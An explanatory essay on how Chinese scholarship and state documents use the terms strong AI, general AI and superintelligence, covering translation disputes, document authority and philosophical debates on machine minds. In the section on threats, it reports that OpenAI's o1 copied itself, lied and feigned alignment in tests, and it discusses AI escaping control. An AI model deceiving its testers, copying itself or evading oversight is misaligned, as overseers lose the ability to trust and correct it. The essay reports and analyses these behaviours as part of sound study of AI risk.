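# Strong AI and superintelligence as terms in Chinese scholarship and state documents

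## The terms and the kinds of Chinese text they appear in

Chinese has three common terms for machines that equal or surpass people: strong AI (强人工智能), superintelligence (超级智能) and super AI (超级人工智能). Philosophers, science writers, lawyers, computer scientists and company executives in China all use them. Officials use a fourth term, general AI (通用人工智能), which overlaps with strong AI. The other three are rare in state documents, meaning laws, plans and other texts that a Party or government body issues in its own name.

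Two texts from early 2026 treat superintelligence differently. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) excerpts an interview in which Peng Fei, a commentator at People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, asked the AI scientist Zeng Yi about the dangers of superintelligence. A month later the national legislature passed the 15th five-year plan, which MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) describes as the country's overarching blueprint to 2030. The plan's chapters on digital technology cover computing power, data, AI agents and robots in some detail, but they contain only one clause on general AI and nothing on superintelligence. A journalist from the Party's newspaper can evidently discuss the subject in print even though the plan omits it. Whether that is strange depends on what the terms mean and how much weight each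 kind of text carries.

### The words

All the terms build on 智能 (zhìnéng, "intelligence"), and most of them on 人工智能 (réngōng zhìnéng, "man-made intelligence"), the ordinary Chinese for AI.

| Chinese | Pronunciation | Literal sense | Usual English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 弱人工智能 | ruò réngōng zhìnéng | weak artificial intelligence | weak AI |
| 强人工智能 | qiáng réngōng zhìnéng | strong artificial intelligence | strong AI |
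| 通用人工智能 | tōngyòng réngōng zhìnéng | generally usable artificial intelligence | artificial general intelligence (AGI), general AI or general-purpose AI |
| 超级智能 | chāojí zhìnéng | super-grade intelligence | superintelligence |
| 超级人工智能, also 超人工智能 | chāojí réngōng zhìnéng, chāo réngōng zhìnéng | super-grade artificial intelligence | super AI, artificial superintelligence (ASI) |

Superintelligence and super AI are near-synonyms for intelligence that surpasses humans in nearly all respects. The Fudan University philosopher Yang Qingfeng uses 超级智能 (superintelligence) in the title of a journal article, 超级人工智能 (super AI) in its keywords and "ASI" in its abstract (Yang (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Resolution of Ontological Dilemmas*).

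The term "strong AI" has two meanings in Chinese writing, one about whether a machine has a mind and the other about how much it can do. The American philosopher John Searle introduced the term for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind, and Chinese philosophers adopted that sense, in which weak AI only simulates thought. In most Chinese technical and popular writing, strong AI means a machine with human-level general ability, and weak AI means one that does only particular tasks, such as recognising faces. If a machine could do every office job as well as a person but had no inner life, an engineer would call it strong AI and a follower of Searle would call it weak AI.

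Zeng's own definitions combine the questions of ability and consciousness. In the China Daily excerpts, AGI is an information-processing tool at or near the human level, while superintelligence surpasses humans in every respect and is also "life-like", with a consciousness of its own. Greater ability does not obviously bring consciousness, so the second part of that definition needs an argument, which the excerpts do not contain. Zeng's advice still depends on superintelligence being conscious, because Zeng hopes that a self-aware machine might develop empathy and moral intuition for itself.

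Other Chinese scholars separate the question of general AI from the question of consciousness. Wang and Ma, in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, argue that general AI of the ChatGPT type is impossible in principle, but they also defend the theoretical case for AI with features of consciousness. These views are incompatible with a single scale of AI development that has consciousness at the top. Yang (2025), in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析*, criticizes the idea that AI develops continuously from narrow AI through general intelligence to superintelligence. Yang sees breaks in this development, including one where AI stops being a tool and becomes an agent.

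### One phrase, two translations

The 2026 five-year plan has a single clause on general AI, 探索通用人工智能发展路径, which is word for word "explore general artificial intelligence development path". It can be translated as "explore paths for developing artificial general intelligence" or as "explore development paths for general-purpose AI". English readers will take the first as a search for a machine with the all-round intelligence of a person, and the second as an interest in software that does many jobs instead of one. Both translations are possible because 通用 is an everyday adjective for things with many uses and also the accepted rendering of the "general" in AGI.

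Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) make the fullest case for the modest reading in *China's Advanced AI Research*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research institute at Georgetown University. In Chinese, they note, "general" comes before "artificial intelligence" as a whole, so it describes the AI and does not refer to the general intelligence of humans. The order that would copy the English, 人工通用智能, is far less common. They also examined hundreds of Chinese documents and found the usual phrase applied to broadly capable AI, which might fall short of human level, match it or exceed it. The evidence from usage is stronger. Word order proves rather little, because people often translate a foreign term into whatever order sounds natural and keep its original meaning.

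CSET's translators have followed this reading, though in at least one case "AGI" would have fit the speaker's meaning better. In *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, Yuan (2025) interviewed Zhu Songchun, who heads Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The translator chose "general purpose" because, according to a note, Chinese writers usually mean broad capability rather than a resemblance to human cognition. But Zhu wants a machine that can take on unlimited tasks, notice for itself what needs doing and decide by its own values. He proposes to test it with a standard modelled on the development of infants.

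Official definitions leave open whether general AI means human-level AI or only multi-purpose software. Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, quotes one from the state-run Economic Daily, which defined general AI as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". This definition doesn't compare the system with humans, though autonomy and creativity are more than one would expect of ordinary multi-purpose software.

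For people who read Chinese policy in English, the choice of translation determines whether Beijing appears to have entered a race with American laboratories or to have restated a nine-year-old interest in versatile software. The consultancy Trivium China, in *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), called the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. A post on the forum LessWrong titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* drew the reply that the phrase had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and meant something closer to general-purpose AI. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research institute, also goes back to 2017 but draws the opposite conclusion, that AGI has been part of the Party's idea of the technological frontier all along.

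The plan's context gives some support to both readings. The next sentence mentions general-purpose language models alongside industry-specific ones, which favours the modest reading. But general-purpose models already exist, so there would be no need to "explore paths" to them. Johanna Costigan, a contributor to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), described official signalling on AGI as sparse but existent, and one ambiguous clause hardly supports a stronger conclusion.

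### How much each kind of text commits the state to

Laws and regulations are the most binding texts. The legislature passes laws, the State Council (China's cabinet) issues regulations under them, and courts and regulators can enforce both against companies and citizens. The Data Security Law of 2021, for instance, restricts what data anyone may send out of the country.

Plans bind officials. The State Council issued *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) with a notice telling every provincial government and ministry to implement it carefully. Its *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, from August 2025, is a set of "opinions" (意见), another form in which the cabinet instructs the bureaucracy. Such texts commit departments to work towards their goals and spend money on them. They give citizens no grounds to sue, and a verb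 like "explore" sets no target that anyone could fail to meet. The legislature approves five-year plans, but Paul Triolo, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, regards them as now being high-level guidance.

A readout is the official summary of a leaders' meeting, and it commits the state to a direction. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's 24-member leading body, asked officials to attach importance to general AI and guard against its risks, without setting a budget or deadline. Within weeks the Beijing city government had issued two documents with concrete measures, including subsidised computing power and shared training data. Leaders' speeches set direction in much the same way. According to *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (Wang, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, Party rules now require officials to check regulatory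 and policy documents against authoritative decisions, including the speeches of the Party leader, Xi Jinping.

This order is based on how specific the obligation is. Ranking by chain of command would give a different order, because the Politburo stands above the State Council. According to Wang, the documents with the most policymaking authority are those the leadership has approved collectively after long bargaining: Party Congress reports, five-year plans and the communiqués of the Central Committee, the larger body from which the Politburo is drawn.

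The Party press comes below these and ranks its own articles. In People's Daily, editorials (社论) come first and articles by an unnamed "commentator" (评论员) second, and both carry views that the Central Committee has approved. Writing teams also publish under collective pen names, such as Ren Zhongping in People's Daily. Articles of this kind don't commit the state to any particular measure, but they set out the line officials should take. *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology forever be a human tool"; Wen, 2026) is a recent pen-name commentary from Qiushi, the Party's theoretical journal. It presents AI as materialised labour and an extension of human intellect, and uses none of the three terms for machines that equal or surpass people. The pen name, Wen Ping, is missing from the chart of Party writing teams that Wang reproduces, so its exact standing is uncertain.

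An article under a real person's name represents only that person's views. Wang calls such pieces semi-authoritative when the author has influence in the Party, because they may reveal one of several positions in a debate that officials are conducting in private. A People's Daily article by Zhang and Huo (2025) is of this type. Zhang Yaqin is a professor at Tsinghua University, and Huo Fupeng directs a centre at the state planning commission. The interview with Zeng has even less authority. Peng Fei's job title is "commentator", but that does not make the interview a commentator article. The opinions are Zeng's, and China Daily printed a disclaimer above them.

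Think tanks under the ministries publish analysis that their parent bodies may or may not adopt. The best known in this field is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which belongs to the industry ministry. DigiChina's *How China talks about ‘agentic AI’* describes it as a centre of published policy thinking on AI agents. University think tanks write more freely. Fudan University's think tank used the term "superintelligence" in the title of a report for a forum at the 2026 World AI Conference (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*).

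Scientists who speak for themselves do not commit the state to anything, even when the state employs them. Zeng works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a government body, but so many Chinese researchers are on a public payroll that this is little evidence of whether Zeng's opinions are official. However, Wang lists the academy among the institutions that the Party asks for confidential lectures and research reports, so a scientist who gives a public warning may also have given it to the Party in private, and outsiders usually cannot tell whether this has happened.

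### Set wording

Officials who write the higher-ranking texts use set wording (提法, tífǎ, roughly "way of putting it") that the leadership has approved and that later documents repeat word for word. The classic study is Schoenhals's *Doing Things with Words in Chinese Politics* (1992), which Robert Barnett summarises in an essay in China Heritage's *Watching China Watching*. Bureaucrats had a saying that a formulation off by a millimetre puts the theory wrong by a thousand kilometres. Schoenhals saw the control of formulations as a form of state power, which the Party exercised through frequent circulars on correct terminology, and thought those circulars did more than ideology to shape how officials talk.

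Wang describes how a phrase gets approved. The leadership appoints a drafting team and gives it instructions, the team writes and takes comments from the officials concerned, and a senior body, typically the Politburo, signs off. This happens through internal channels (内部, nèibù), where cadres may disagree without the public knowing. In 1986 a group working on political reform spent two days settling on one phrase, "building a socialist democracy", which went into the next Party Congress report. A phrase can also start much lower down. Xi's 2016 call for a "world-class military" very likely grew out of research by air force theorists some years earlier.

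Once the leaders approve a phrase, internal bulletins and then People's Daily explain it, and officials show loyalty by repeating it exactly. This is called 表态 (biǎotài), declaring where one stands. Rewording the phrase looks like altering the policy, and failing to repeat it can look like dissent.

A new phrase therefore tends to enter use slowly, because leaders have to agree on it before anyone below them can safely use it. In 2014 Xi began trying out slogans that put national security on a level with economic growth. The formula in use since 2002 had ranked development first, and other leaders did not take up the new slogans. They collectively backed the final version, an "integrated approach to development and security" (统筹发展和安全), only in 2020. Wang searched a database of Chinese newspapers and found 40 uses of it in 2019, 655 in 2020 and 1,594 in 2021. Xi applied the phrase to AI in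 July 2026, while warning that the technology was a "double-edged sword", according to Wen's commentary.

Even a leader's signature phrase can be slow to reach its final form. Researchers at the China Media Project, which studies Party language, expected the long official name of Xi's doctrine to be shortened to "Xi Jinping Thought" within a year of the 2017 Party Congress. They admitted in Hong Kong Free Press (2019) that it was taking longer. In the meantime, the press used what they call transitional phrases.

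A word may also circulate for years without becoming official. The China Media Project (2012) sorts political vocabulary by colour, from deep red for Maoist relics to deep blue for terms that the authorities prohibit. Light blue is for popular words that the media may print but leaders rarely if ever use. "Civilizational state" is a current example, since scholars debate the idea but the China Media Project finds it generally absent from official discourse. Superintelligence looks much the same in 2026, common in journals and interviews but rare in state plans.

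The comparison with set wording is limited because superintelligence and general AI are technical nouns. Set wording, as Wang defines it, expresses a political judgement that can be clearly traced to the leadership, whereas a drafter could in principle use either noun without anyone having ruled on it. A position, such as the Politburo's 2023 instruction to attach importance to general AI, does need approval. Counting how often a noun occurs in one document is not much help either. Many foreign analysts emphasised that "security" appeared 91 times in the 2022 Party Congress report, up from 54 in the previous one, but the Party School's newspaper had criticised this way of reading Party documents ten years earlier. Wang advises looking at where a phrase first appeared, which leaders took it up, and whether it has become part of the standard passages of major documents.

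## Strong AI as a claim about minds in Chinese philosophy

Many Chinese philosophers still use strong AI (强人工智能) in John Searle's sense, as the name of a claim about minds. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used the term for the view, held by some AI researchers, that a programmed computer literally understands things and that its program also explains how people understand them. He contrasted it with weak AI, the view that a computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind because it lets people state and test hypotheses more exactly. He had no objection to weak AI but thought strong AI was false.

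### The Chinese room

Searle was considering a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. If a man in a story gets a burnt hamburger at a restaurant and storms out without paying, a human reader can infer that he didn't eat it. Schank's machines could make similar inferences from stored information about restaurants, and supporters of strong AI regarded this as understanding.

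Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing. He has rules in English for matching the symbols in the second batch to those in the first by shape alone, and more English rules that tell him which symbols to hand back in response to the third. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers, and the English rules the program. He gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding, because he does everything a computer does when it runs the program. The program supplies syntax, which is rules about the shapes of symbols, but no semantics,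 which links the symbols to what they stand for.

Researchers at Berkeley gave what Searle called the systems reply. They said that the man is part of a larger system, which also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese even if he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese. Some defenders might say that the man now contains two systems, one that understands English and another that understands Chinese. Searle replied that the Chinese system knows only that one squiggle follows another, whereas the English system knows that the stories are about restaurants.

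This answer is less decisive than Searle took it to be. The man's failure to find any understanding of Chinese in himself does not prove that nothing he is running understands it, because Searle's opponents deny that he would have access to that understanding. Searle complained that their only grounds for their view were the quality of the answers, when the dispute was about whether good answers show understanding. Both criticisms seem fair to me, but neither settles whether the system understands.

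Searle accepted that machines can think. He wrote that people are machines of a kind, and that an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain could think too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* takes the argument's broader conclusion to be that minds must result from biological processes, but Searle allowed that other physical or chemical processes might also produce them and called this an empirical question. He ruled out only that a machine could understand solely because it ran the right program. He also assumed that the answers given by the man in the room were perfect, so the argument puts no limit on what a computer without understanding might do.

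### How the term reached Chinese philosophy

Chinese philosophers were writing about AI before Searle's 1980 paper. Their framework was dialectical materialism, the Marxist doctrine that mind depends on matter and that people develop their minds through practical activity. In its vocabulary, a subject (主体) knows and acts on an object (客体). In 1978 Chen Bu described AI as turning the subject's capacity for knowledge into an object, which people then study and simulate. Under this description, the machine is an object however intelligent it becomes. *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?* (Yuan Wei, 2021) quotes Chen's description with approval.

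If thought is something matter does when it is organised in the right way, a materialist could expect suitably organised silicon to think. The resistance to the idea of machine minds comes instead from what Marxism says about labour. Yuan Wei cites Friedrich Engels's statement that labour created man himself. On that view, a mind has a social history that nobody can install in a machine.

Searle's argument reached later writers through translation. Yuan Wei, like Wang and Ma, takes the Chinese room from a 2006 Chinese edition of an anthology by the British philosopher Margaret Boden, which also contains Alan Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think. The citations show only where these writers read Searle, and the term 强人工智能 may well have been in use earlier.

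By 2016 his distinction was appearing in discussions of current events. *“强人工智能”将如何改变世界* ("How 'strong AI' will change the world"), an essay from that year, classed AlphaGo, the program that had just beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol, as weak AI. Such a machine might well pass Turing's test by conversing like a person, but the essay treated this as irrelevant to whether it had two marks of a mind, intentionality (the capacity of thoughts to be about something) and qualia (the felt quality of experience).

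Much of the later argument appeared in the Journal of Dialectics of Nature, which shares its name with an unfinished book by Engels. The journal printed sharply opposed views on machine minds. Other philosophers drew on different traditions. Xu Yingjin's 2013 book *心智、语言和机器* ("Mind, Language and Machine") brought Wittgenstein's philosophy into dialogue with AI science, and Yuan Wei cites Xu for the view that AI has obvious scholarly ties to the philosophy of mind.

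### AI as a product of human labour

Yuan Wei, who teaches at Sun Yat-sen University's School of Marxism, argues that people who fear rule by AI unknowingly assume that AI is a kind of person. In his view, practice (实践), the purposeful activity by which people change the world, makes someone a person, and AI is incapable of it.

Yuan Wei gives four reasons. First, people act with a purpose, as in Marx's remark that even the worst architect differs from the best bee by building the structure in his head first. AI only carries out instructions, and this includes machine learning, because an algorithm fixes in advance how and what the system can learn. Second, people invent things that nature would never have produced, whereas AI cannot go beyond its rules. Third, people know what they are doing. Citing the Chinese room, Yuan Wei concludes that AlphaGo beat Lee without knowing that it was playing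 Go. Fourth, people put their knowledge and needs into the things they make and learn from those things, but a machine has no needs, not even an animal's hunger. He concludes that AI is "machine 2.0", an upgraded machine that can replace some mental labour as well as physical labour but cannot surpass people in every respect or rule them.

Searle's Chinese room argument is not enough to show that AI can never engage in practice, as Yuan Wei claims. Searle used it to argue that a program is not sufficient for a mind, and he left open that people might build a thinking artefact by other means. The point about invention concerns what programs can produce, not whether they are aware of producing it, and later systems have made it hard to maintain. Even in 2021, Yuan Wei reported that a Baidu speech-recognition system had got 3.1% of words wrong in one test, compared with an average of about 5%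 for people. A machine can evidently outperform people at a task without engaging in practice in his sense, and the definition of practice does not limit how many tasks this could apply to.

In the other half of the paper, Yuan Wei argues that the danger comes from AI's owners rather than the machine. Whoever owns AI decides what it is for, and ownership is part of the mode of production (生产方式), Marx's term for how a society organises its economy. Under capitalism, he expects AI to put workers out of work, widen inequality and turn private information into a commodity. A rich minority may use it to upgrade their own bodies and their children's genes. Rivalry between capitalist states may also lead to a war with intelligent weapons, perhaps combined with nuclear ones, that could destroy humanity. Under socialism, he argues, the same machines would give people free time. Some risks would remain,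 such as individuals using AI to attack one another, but he considers them controllable and credits China with an unmatched institutional advantage.

Liu Haijun (2021), in *人工智能的文明作用及其发展悖论* ("The civilising role of AI and the paradoxes of its development"), reaches a similar conclusion from Marx's *Capital*. Liu argues that AI raises output and cuts the labour people need to do, but private ownership separates workers from the means of production, so the gains turn into unemployment and low wages. Liu also thinks only public ownership can resolve this. The idea still appears in the 2026 commentary in Qiushi.

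This approach is useful for understanding unemployment, surveillance and weapons, which depend on who owns the machines and what those owners want. An analysis that looks only at the machine's inner life will miss these problems. But ownership only determines who gives the instructions. A complex system might not carry them out as its owners meant, and this could happen as easily with a publicly owned system as with a private one.

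### The functionalist case for machine consciousness

Functionalism defines a mental state by what it does. Wang and Ma, of Xiamen University's philosophy department, explain it with a mousetrap. Anything that catches mice is a mousetrap, whatever its materials and mechanism. Likewise, pain is whatever state results from bodily injury and produces the usual reactions. That state may be the firing of certain nerve fibres in people, something else in a dog, and an electronic state in a properly programmed computer. Philosophers call this multiple realisation, and Wang and Ma conclude from it that a machine could in principle be conscious.

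The conclusion follows if functionalism is true, but Searle was arguing against views of this kind. He held that a simulation of the brain's organisation leaves out the brain's causal power to produce a mind. He imagined a man operating water pipes with one connection for every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain, and concluded that there was no understanding in the man, the pipes or the two together. Someone who shares that intuition will not accept the mousetrap as a model for pain.

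Wang and Ma reply directly to the Chinese room in two ways. First, they appeal to the American philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that a device carries information about something when its state depends on that thing in the right way. If this is a rudimentary form of intentionality, things without minds can have it too, and engineers might build on it. Second, they imagine a successor to GPT-4 in a robot's body that connects the words it hears with the objects around it and with its own plans for action. They write that such a robot should count as understanding meaning, and they credit the idea to an anonymous reviewer.

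Searle had already discussed a robot of this sort in 1980. He imagined himself inside it, receiving some Chinese symbols from a television camera and sending out others to move its arms and legs, and said he would still understand nothing. Wang and Ma don't answer this. They also don't mention that Searle saw the robot reply as a concession, since its supporters no longer claimed that symbol manipulation is enough. An argument for machine minds that depends on cameras and limbs may be a good one, but it doesn't defend strong AI as Searle defined it.

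Wang and Ma's argument against general AI is weaker. They imagine a virus that threatens to wipe out humanity but does not harm dogs, so surgeons save people by moving their brains into dogs' bodies. Our usual ways of telling people from dogs would then be useless. Wang and Ma infer that the differences we rely on are only accidental, and so are the differences between human intelligence and a machine built to match it. They argue that because there is no principled way to tell the two apart, the question of whether general AI is possible has no cognitive meaning, and so general AI is impossible. In their view, super AI avoids this problem because it would be obviously different from us, just as we can recognise a bald man without knowing exactly how few hairs make someone bald.

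The comparison with baldness weakens their argument, because a man can be on the boundary between bald and not bald even if that boundary is blurred. If nobody could tell a machine's intelligence from a person's, most engineers would say they had built general AI.

Cheng's *From A Man-Machine Relationship to Inter Human Relations* (2019) extends functionalism to the definition of a human being. While Yuan Wei defines people by practice, an essence that machines lack, Cheng would define them by function. "Uncontrolled" robots could then count as new humans, and dealings with them would become relations between humans. Cheng adds that human supremacy is not self-evident, and suggests that people could avoid elimination by enhancing themselves, living in parallel with machines or merging with them.

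### Between mindless and minded machines

Wei Yidong (2025), in *How to Choose the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, tries to find a middle position between these. Wei Yidong classifies AI using the character 魅 (mèi), which originally meant a demon or spirit and came to mean charm. Mindless AI, where Wei Yidong places present-day systems, is 祛魅 (the spirit driven out). Minded AI, which would be conscious, is 返魅 (the spirit restored). Between them is 拟魅, AI that imitates a mind.

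Wei Yidong, a philosopher at Shanxi University, doubts that anyone can build an AI with a mind, because human intelligence came from a long genetic and cultural evolution that silicon machines have not undergone. Trying would probably produce what the paper calls a 有芯僵尸, a "zombie with a chip" (a pun, since the words for "chip" and "mind" are both pronounced xīn). Even if a machine did become conscious, we would have to judge by testing its behaviour, and philosophers have no agreed way of inferring another mind from behaviour. Wei therefore recommends imitation, for example with chips modelled on the brain's neurons, and wants society to place strict limits on conscious machines where necessary.

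This is clear enough as engineering advice, but the middle category is less intermediate than the scheme suggests. Wei Yidong says the aim is to make AI more humane and ethical without giving it real life or consciousness. By Searle's standard, such a machine has no mind, even if it behaves better.

### Self-awareness as the danger

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, takes the prospect of superintelligence much more seriously. Zhao (2019) argues in *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?* that danger will come from AI's self-consciousness "rather than its capacity". He thinks a machine would challenge humanity once it could reflect on its own system and remake it under new rules, especially if it could also invent an all-purpose language equal to human ones. It would be most dangerous if it learned human desires, emotions and values, which he considers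 the source of all hostility.

But the self-consciousness Zhao describes is largely a program's capacity to inspect and rewrite its own code, which engineers can observe and test whether or not the program feels anything. His proposed safeguards fit this reading. Ding's *The Bostrom of China?* summarises an essay in which Zhao calls for boundless energy supplies, so that people and a superintelligence need not compete for resources, and for a bomb that destroys any AI system that tries to modify its own programming. To compete for energy, a machine only has to need it and be good at getting it. The bomb would respond to an act, so nobody would first have to establish that the machine was self-aware. Zhao also wants a new world politics based on his idea of "all under heaven" (天下, tiānxià).

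These philosophers disagree more sharply about whether to give AI human values than about metaphysics. Wang and Ma would give AI compassion as early as possible, along with as much human wisdom and consciousness as they can, because they think this would probably prevent it from exterminating or enslaving people. Zhao thinks the worst case is an AI that learns human emotions and values. They disagree partly about which values the machine would pick up. Humans have set examples of both compassion and conquest, and neither side explains how a designer would pass on only the compassion.

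Qin Zizhong, in *人工智能的心智及其限度* ("The mind of AI and its limits"), objects that Zhao defined human self-awareness without showing how a machine would acquire it or how anyone could test for it. Qin proposes a test based on how an agent ranks its values, which checks whether the rankings within its picture of itself and within its goals are consistent and connected with each other. A system could presumably pass by keeping its rankings consistent and connected, so this test too may detect a form of organisation rather than an inner life.

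### Whether a machine without consciousness can be a threat

Several of these writers share an inference that Yu Hai stated most plainly at a public discussion printed by the Shanghai newspaper 文汇报 (2017). An engineer had asked about the historian Yuval Noah Harari's prediction that inorganic beings would end the human species. Yu replied that Harari was right that machines had intelligence without consciousness, but that his prediction assumed they were conscious and was otherwise completely void. The 2016 essay on strong AI makes a similar argument from AlphaGo's status as a tool. Yuan Wei bases the inference on practice instead of consciousness.

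The inference is that a machine must want to harm or rule people in order to threaten them, that wanting requires consciousness, and that machines have none. Critics usually dispute the first two steps. They argue that a machine needs only a goal, in the sense of an outcome its behaviour reliably steers towards, and enough ability to reach it despite obstacles. If people are among the obstacles, they are in danger whether or not the machine feels anything about them. AlphaGo had a goal in this sense, and it beat Lee even if it did not know it was playing Go.

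Searle's argument doesn't support the other side either, because the room produces perfect answers without any understanding. If the questions were about how to break into a bank instead of about hamburgers, the man in the room would give equally good instructions.

Some of the Chinese texts can be used to make the same reply. In *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the age of AI"), Han Shuifa (2019) warns that a superintelligence that surpassed people in intellect and other respects could dominate, enslave or even eliminate them. This describes the danger entirely in terms of ability. The 2016 essay compares loss of control over AI with loss of control over aircraft, dams and nuclear power. The comparison is meant to calm readers, but a dam can destroy a town even though it has no intentions, and AI, unlike a dam, might adapt when engineers try to repair it.

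In a footnote, Wei Yidong cites a news report that OpenAI's o1 model would copy itself and even lie, and that it pretended to share its developers' aims in as many as 37% of tests. Wei warns there that a future general AI might hide its abilities and intentions and escape human control. Yet in the main text, Wei classes today's systems as mindless and calls for strict limits only on conscious machines. If a mindless model can already deceive its testers, strict limits should not depend on whether a machine is conscious.

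The reply shows only that an unconscious machine could be a threat. How likely that is depends on how capable such machines become and how well people can set their goals. Consciousness also still matters for other questions, such as whether a machine can deserve blame or suffer harm. Qin separates the fear that AI without self-awareness will make society more unequal from the fear that self-aware AI will take over. Someone who accepts the reply would add a third fear, that AI without self-awareness will escape control.

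### What the word still suggests

These arguments have influenced the vocabulary. Wang and Ma list strong AI and general AI in a footnote as two names for one type of system, which is the engineers' usage. Some pages later, when they discuss whether AI could have moral standing, they write of a "strong AI" type that has self-awareness and can think and decide independently. They had earlier described general AI as a system with a full range of cognitive abilities that can perform all sorts of tasks, learn and adapt to new surroundings, but had not mentioned self-awareness.

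Wei Yidong similarly opens a paper by equating strong AI with embodied or general AI, but ends by suggesting that people could combine specialised systems into a so-called general AI and would not need conscious machines. The next sentence calls those conscious machines strong AI, adding "having self-awareness" in brackets. Legal scholars also associate strong AI with consciousness. In *人工智能是适格的刑事责任主体吗？* ("Is AI a fit subject of criminal responsibility?"), Ye Liangfang observes that the case for holding AI criminally responsible presupposes future strong AI, and argues that this case fails if intelligence includes mind and consciousness as well as algorithms.

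Most Chinese engineers define 强人工智能 without reference to minds, and other terms can also be linked to consciousness, as "superintelligence" is in Zeng Yi's China Daily interview. Lin Zuoquan (2025), in *人工意识* ("Artificial consciousness"), cites surveys in which the public tends to believe that chatbots are conscious while experts tend to disagree, so readers may assume a machine has a mind whatever it is called. Still, 强人工智能 raises the question of whether the machine has a mind, which writers can avoid by using 通用人工智能 to discuss what it can do.

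## Weak, strong and super AI in popular science and criminal law, 2015 to 2020

Many Chinese readers probably first met strong AI (强人工智能) as the middle step of a scale in a translated blog essay, *The AI Revolution* (Urban, 2015). The first part was published in January on the American blog Wait But Why. A Chinese translation followed in February and spread on WeChat under a title saying that AI had reached the "singularity", the point at which machines overtake people.

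Urban sorted AI by capability into artificial narrow intelligence, artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence. In Chinese, these became weak AI (弱人工智能), strong AI and super AI (超人工智能).

On Urban's scale, weak and strong AI are stages that a machine moves through by gaining abilities, and no stage concerns minds. Searle used the terms for two claims about computers, so a machine could not pass from one to the other by improving. His question also had a yes-or-no answer, which left no room for a third stage. The Chinese words make it easy to read the terms as stages, since 弱 and 强 are the everyday words for feeble and powerful, whereas "narrow" and "general" describe breadth.

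In the second part of the essay, on Wait But Why, Urban explained why the last step was alarming. He pictured intelligence as a staircase. A machine that could improve itself might take years to climb one stair at the level of a chimpanzee, but only hours once it stood two stairs above humans, because each improvement would make it better at finding the next. This process is called an intelligence explosion. Urban also reported the sceptics' reply that each improvement may be harder to find than the last, so that the two effects cancel out.

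For dates, Urban relied on a 2013 survey of AI experts by Vincent Müller and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. The median respondent gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. The median answers for superintelligence were a 10% chance within two years of human-level AI and a 75% chance within thirty. Urban guessed that the chance would reach 50% after about twenty years and added this to 2040 to get 2060, a date the experts had not given.

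The essay was influential in English too. Muehlhauser (2015) corrected many of its details in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, but broadly agreed with Urban. He thought the two posts were probably among the most-read introductions to the subject since Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil, an American inventor, had predicted that the singularity would come in 2045. Urban's admiring portrait of him was easy for a Chinese critic to attack.

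### William Wang's case against the singularity

In June 2015 the China Computer Federation's magazine printed a rebuttal, *奇点理论* ("The singularity theory"), by William Wang (2015), a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University who worked on language and speech. He asked whether the theory was science or junk science, and wrote that the translated essay had left readers wondering whether all they could do was wait for death. He counted 超人工智能 among its sensational terms, along with time travel, and complained that its hand-drawn charts lacked sources and real data.

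He took his test from the US National Academy of Sciences, which defines a scientific theory as a well-supported explanation of some part of nature, built from facts, laws, inferences and tested hypotheses. He argued that Kurzweil's theory failed because it had no strict mathematical statement, no proof, no usable technique, no checkable measure and no repeatable experiment. The idea had begun with the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and it had not led to any useful technology in the ten years since Kurzweil's book.

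William Wang then checked Kurzweil's standing as a researcher. He searched the paper library of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and found nothing by Kurzweil or about the singularity theory. In DBLP, a German index of computer science publications, he found only a few items from the previous twenty years, which he dismissed as abstracts without technical content or articles without data. He credited speech recognition and speech synthesis to Bell Labs, IBM and Carnegie Mellon rather than to Kurzweil. He also noted that Kurzweil, who reported taking 250 supplement pills a day to live until the singularity, sold his own brand of longevity products. He concluded that Kurzweil was a successful businessman rather than a computer scientist, and that people had no need at all to worry about their safety.

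The first part of this argument is sound, because Kurzweil got his date by extending a trend, and nobody had a theory of intelligence from which to derive it. But a forecast can still come true without meeting the standard for a scientific theory. The literature search is weaker evidence, because it measures one man's publications, and whether superintelligence is possible does not depend on who wrote about it. Urban credited Kurzweil with several inventions, including the first flatbed scanner and a reading machine for the blind, but William Wang left readers to look into these themselves. He also did not mention the expert survey, the main evidence in the essay that did not come from Kurzweil.

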